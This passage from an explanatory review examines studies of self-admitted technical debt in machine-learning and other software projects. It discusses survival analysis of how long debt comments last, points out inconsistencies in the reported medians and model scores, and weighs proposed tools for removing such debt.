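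For model-building code, Bhatia and colleagues recommend tests to check that the output always has the right shape, whatever the input, and that the same random seed always gives the same result. They also suggest requiring tests to run a minimum share of the statements in preprocessing and model code before a change is merged, and give 80% as an example. They would rerun the model regularly, perhaps every night, on a fixed validation dataset and compare its accuracy with earlier runs. This check suits ML particularly well because it would catch a loss of accuracy that raises no error. These recommendations are based more on how ML systems fail than on the 17 comments about missing tests.

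The authors also propose "debt labs" for ML courses, in which students find admitted debt in an open-source project, write a plan for removing it and carry out one fix. The labs would concentrate on requirement debt and model building because these have the largest shares. Configuration may deserve more of the time, however, because an unjustified number of training iterations looks like ordinary code and is harder to recognise than an unbuilt feature.

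## How long does admitted debt last, and which debt lasts longest?

Measuring how long admitted debt lasts is difficult because many of the comments are still in the code when a study ends. Leaving them out makes debt look shorter-lived than it is, since long-lasting comments are more likely to be among them.

Melin, Eisty and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software*, traced 18,953 admissions of debt in the code comments of nine scientific projects. Developers had removed 38% of them overall, with the share ranging from 15% to 59% across projects. The removed comments had lasted about 690 days on average, with a median of more than 278 days. These lifespans exclude comments that were still in the code.

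Survival analysis uses the unfinished cases as well. If a comment was still there when observation ended, statisticians call it censored: it lasted at least that long, and nobody knows how much longer. Bhatia and colleagues used the standard Kaplan-Meier estimate of the probability that a comment lasts beyond time $t$:

$$S(t)=\prod_{i:\,t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is a time at which at least one comment disappeared, $d_i$ is the number that disappeared then, and $n_i$ is the number still under observation just before $t_i$.

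Suppose there are five comments. Developers delete three after 30, 100 and 200 days, and the other two are censored after 60 and 500 days.

| Day | Event | Comments under observation | Factor | $S(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Deletion | 5 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| 60 | Observation ends for one comment | 4 | – | 0.80 |
| 100 | Deletion | 3 | 2/3 | 0.53 |
| 200 | Deletion | 2 | 1/2 | 0.27 |
| 500 | Observation ends for the last comment | 1 | – | 0.27 |

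The median lifetime is 200 days, when $S(t)$ first drops to 0.5 or below. The three deleted comments alone have a median of 100 days.

### The headline figures and the curves

Bhatia and colleagues used this method to measure how long a clean file goes before it gets its first admitted debt, and how long that debt then lasts. They report that debt appears after a median of 10 days in ML projects and 1,405 days in non-ML projects, or "140 times earlier" in ML projects. They also report that developers remove it 3.7 times faster in ML projects, after a median of 1.1 years compared with 4.1 years in the others.

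These medians don't fit the survival curves in the same paper.

| | ML | Non-ML |
|---|---|---|
| Stated median time to first debt | 10 days | 1,405 days |
| Files still free of debt after one year | 36% | 90% |
| Files still free of debt after four years | 5% | over 70% |
| Stated median time to removal | 1.1 years | 4.1 years |
| Debt still present after two years | 89% | 94% |
| Median project lifetime | 1.15 years | 4.16 years |

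(The caption of one graph gives 95% instead of 90% for non-ML files after one year.)

If more than 70% of non-ML files are still clean after four years, their median time to first debt must be longer than four years, so 1,405 days is too short to be the median for all of them. It may be the median for only the files that did get debt. The curves show an ML median under one year and a non-ML median over four, so the ratio is at least four. ML files clearly get their first admitted debt sooner, but it is uncertain what the two numbers used to calculate "140 times" mean.

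The 10 days may also be partly due to files that were added with their comments already written. When somebody uploads a folder of installed packages, every "TODO" inside it is present from the day its file first appears in the project's history.

The removal medians are further off. Half of the ML debt can't have been removed within 1.1 years if 89% of it is still there after two. Both medians are almost identical to the median project lifetimes, probably because the authors took the median of all the durations, including the censored ones, as if those comments had been removed at the last snapshot. Since most comments were still in place, that would mainly measure how long the projects had existed.

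The curves can still provide a comparison. If comments disappear at a constant yearly rate $\lambda$, then $S(t)=e^{-\lambda t}$, so

$$\lambda=-\frac{\ln S(2)}{2}$$

This gives 0.058 for ML debt and 0.031 for non-ML debt, a ratio of 1.9 instead of 3.7. At those rates, half of the ML debt would remain after 12 years and half of the non-ML debt after 22. These calculations are not in the paper, and they assume a constant rate for simplicity. ML developers seem to remove debt faster, but developers in both groups leave nearly all of it in place for at least two years.

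### Does a deleted comment mean a repaid debt?

Bhatia and colleagues suggest that ML developers may know how quickly debt builds up and put more effort into removing it. Their own cautions point to a less flattering explanation, that developers sometimes delete the code instead of repairing it. In 52% of ML removals, the whole file disappeared along with the comment, as it would if a team abandoned an experiment and deleted the script. The researchers also warn that the ML projects have short histories, and that debt can remain in the code after somebody deletes the comment about it.

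In an earlier study of five Java projects, *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018) examined 1,983 comments that had apparently disappeared from methods (named blocks of code). They found that 292 of these, about 15%, had not really been removed, because somebody had renamed the file, moved the comment or reworded it. Bhatia and colleagues don't describe a similar check, so some of the removals they counted may be comments that moved elsewhere.

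For the remaining 1,691 comments, Zampetti and colleagues compared the code before and after. The totals below are the sums of their figures for the five projects.

| What happened to the code | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developers deleted the whole class | 500 | 30% |
| Developers deleted the method | 236 | 14% |
| The method stayed the same | 176 | 10% |
| Developers changed the method | 779 | 46% |

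Zampetti and colleagues call the removals in the top two rows accidental, and put them at 20% to 50% in their abstract. The range in their table is higher, from 26% in Camel to 60% in Log4j and Tomcat. "Accidental" is a little too strong, because deleting a method is sometimes the repair. For example, someone proposed in a Camel comment getting rid of some lookup methods, and a developer later removed them.

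In the third row, developers removed only the comment admitting the debt. Sometimes that was reasonable. For example, a Tomcat developer deleted a comment about a possible feature after deciding that the feature would make the code "messy". Even the last row overstates the number of repairs, because in 339 of those 779 cases the developer had changed more than half of the method, perhaps for other reasons. Developers acknowledged the removal in the commit message in only about 8% of all cases.

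So fewer than half of the removals in these Java projects could have been repairs. The share is unlikely to be higher in ML code if 52% of removals there coincide with the deletion of the file.

### What long-lasting debt has in common

To find out which debt lasts longest, Bhatia and colleagues calculated the time from introduction to removal for 6,427 comments in ML projects. They then trained a model to distinguish the quarter with the longest lifetimes from the quarter with the shortest. By this description, the data exclude comments that nobody had removed, so "long-lasting" debt means debt that was removed slowly, and the most persistent debt is missing.

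The group sizes are also puzzling. Bhatia and colleagues report 2,595 comments in each group, but a quarter of 6,427 is about 1,607. Groups of 2,595 would each hold about 40% of the comments, leaving only a fifth in the middle.

The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. It used ten measures of the commit, the file and the timing. The researchers had discarded other measures that largely duplicated these. They trained the model on 100 random samples and tested it each time on the comments left out. The median F1 score was 95.8%, with a precision of 93% and a recall of 98.8%.

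That score is probably too good. Several measures, such as the total size of the commit, are the same for every comment added in the same commit. Those comments are often removed together too, for instance when somebody deletes the file. If some of them are in the training sample and others in the test sample, the model only has to recognise the commit. Keeping all of a project's comments on one side of the split would prevent this, but the authors describe splitting by individual comment.

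To see which measures mattered, the authors used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory. The Shapley value of measure $j$ is its average contribution to a prediction over all the combinations of other measures that it could join:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{A\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|A|!\,(|F|-|A|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(A\cup\{j\})-v(A)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the full set of ten measures, and $v(A)$ is the prediction based only on the measures in $A$. The number of directories that a commit touched ranked highest, followed by the commit's churn. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that long-lasting debt enters in large changes spread over many files. Their chart averages the absolute Shapley values, so it shows that commit size matters but not whether debt from larger commits lasts longer. In their replication, Selvanayagam and colleagues report that debt from commits of more than 500 lines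 or ten files does last longer, by a factor of three to four.

Developers added the long-lasting debt a median of 231 days into the project and the short-lived debt a median of 7 days in. Project length may explain part of this difference. A project that ran for two months can only contain debt that was added early and lasted a short time, whereas an older project can also contain debt that was added late and lasted for years.

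Another of the ten measures may partly reveal how long the debt lasted. The authors define it as the time between the "latest" commit and the one that introduced the debt. If "latest" means the last commit in the project, the measure sets an upper limit on the recorded lifetime, because a comment written 50 days before that commit can't have a recorded lifetime of 51 days. Elsewhere they call it "Last Commit Time", which could mean the time since the previous commit and would avoid this problem. The measure ranks fifth of the ten, so it matters which meaning is right.

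Long-lasting debt also tended to be in simpler files, with a median cyclomatic complexity of 25, compared with 40 for debt that was removed quickly. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that developers concentrate on complicated files and regard shortcuts in simple ones as harmless. It is equally possible that developers edit complicated files more often and delete more comments along the way. The finding is somewhat prominent in the abstract, but complexity ranks only eighth among the ten measures.

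Selvanayagam and colleagues trained similar models and reached an accuracy of 96% for ML, 82% for LLM and 74% for non-ML projects. They think ML debt is easier to predict because ML projects follow similar workflows. But if ML projects more often add many debt comments in one large commit, the models could also score highest there by recognising the commit.

### The replication's timings

Selvanayagam and colleagues also repeated the survival analysis, using the complete history of each repository.

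| | LLM | ML | Non-ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median days from start of project to its first debt | 492 | 204 | 1,005 |
| Median days from creation of a file to its first debt | 1,144 | 441 | 2,152 |
| Median days from introduction to removal | 553 | 401 | 776 |
| Share of all debt removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| Share of files' first debt removed | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

The order is the same as in the original study, with ML debt introduced and removed soonest. Non-ML debt lasts 1.9 times as long as ML debt, which happens to match the ratio from the original curves. The lifetimes themselves differ greatly, since a median of 401 days is hard to reconcile with 89% of debt surviving for two years. Bhatia and colleagues describe timing the removal of debt from its first introduction into a file, which may explain the difference. If their curves cover only that debt, they agree quite well with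 the last row of the table.

Selvanayagam and colleagues conclude from this row that the first shortcut in a file becomes permanent because later code depends on it, but the numbers behind that conclusion look unreliable. For both ML rates to be right, developers must have removed about 85% of the later admissions and only 3% of the first ones. That difference is implausibly large for comments that are often in the same file.

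The two removal rates for non-ML projects can't both be right. Bhatia et al. found 14,805 admissions, of which 10,359 were the first in their file, and developers had removed only 432 of those first admissions. At least 9,927 admissions therefore remained, so the overall removal rate can't exceed 33%, yet the table gives 55.8%. Tracing a few dozen first admissions by hand would probably show where the error is.

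The LLM figures also have a problem. The median wait of 1,144 days is longer than any file in the LLM repositories can have existed, because the oldest of those repositories were only about 1,100 days old when data collection ended.

Selvanayagam and colleagues disagree most with the original study on how soon ML files get their first debt, finding 441 days instead of 10. They attribute the difference to the projects maturing. They argue that in 2021 the projects were full of experimental files that had debt right away, and that by 2025 developers had deleted or stabilised many of these files.

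But a repository's complete history includes its deleted files, and the time between a file's creation and its first debt is fixed once that debt appears. Newer files could raise the median if developers kept them clean for much longer, but the paper doesn't separate old files from new ones. Cutting off the histories at summer 2021 would test the paper's explanation. If the median doesn't return to about 10 days, the difference must come from the method or the choice of projects.

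Recupito and colleagues looked at 185 admissions specific to deep learning in 40 projects. All 185 were still in the code, so every case is censored. With no removals, each $d_i$ in the Kaplan-Meier formula is zero and $S(t)$ never drops below 1. The study can therefore show how old this debt is, but not how long such debt usually lasts.

The oldest debt concerned hardware and training, and some of it was years old. Debt concerning programming interfaces and pipeline design was younger. Nobody had resolved any of the debt in Recupito and colleagues' sample, though they say that developers resolve these two kinds "more quickly". The comments could also be younger because developers started writing them more recently.

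Their data are more useful for showing how developers introduced the debt. Of the 181 admissions whose commits they could classify, developers added 64 while building new features, 55 while fixing bugs and 41 while improving existing features. They added only 12 while refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does.

### Refactoring windows, flags, heat-maps and bots

Bhatia and colleagues recommend that teams schedule refactoring soon after periods of high churn. An automatic check would flag commits in the top quarter for churn relative to the size of the code, and developers would review them in the next sprint (a short planning period, often two weeks). They write that timely intervention can make debt "approximately 20%" less likely to persist, but they don't show how they derived this number, and their study did not test any intervention. The advice is still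 sensible, because developers remember what they meant by a comment a week after writing it.

For experiments, the authors suggest feature flags, switches that turn a piece of code on or off while the program runs. Researchers could then try a prototype without affecting what users see. A system would archive branches left unmerged for some weeks and prompt a review of any flag older than one release. These deadlines are essential because a forgotten flag leaves behind the kind of dead experimental path that worried Sculley and colleagues.

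Debt heat-maps would colour the parts of a proposed change where the detector finds an admission, so that reviewers notice them before accepting the change. This proposal probably takes the least effort of them all, and it flags the debt while the programmer is still working on the code. False alarms would be a nuisance, though, because reviewers soon learn to ignore a warning that is often wrong.

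Bhatia and colleagues also propose a bot that would remind the programmer if an admission is still there after two weeks or after a release. Public dashboards would show how much debt each project had resolved, to create "gentle social pressure". With 89% of ML debt surviving for two years, the bot would send reminders about almost all of it. The quickest way to stop them would be to delete the comment and leave the code unchanged, as developers did in a tenth of the removals that Zampetti and colleagues examined. The dashboard would then count the debt as resolved, and the next programmer would lose the only warning about it. A better bot would check whether the code beside a deleted comment had also changed, and ask for a reason if it hadn't.
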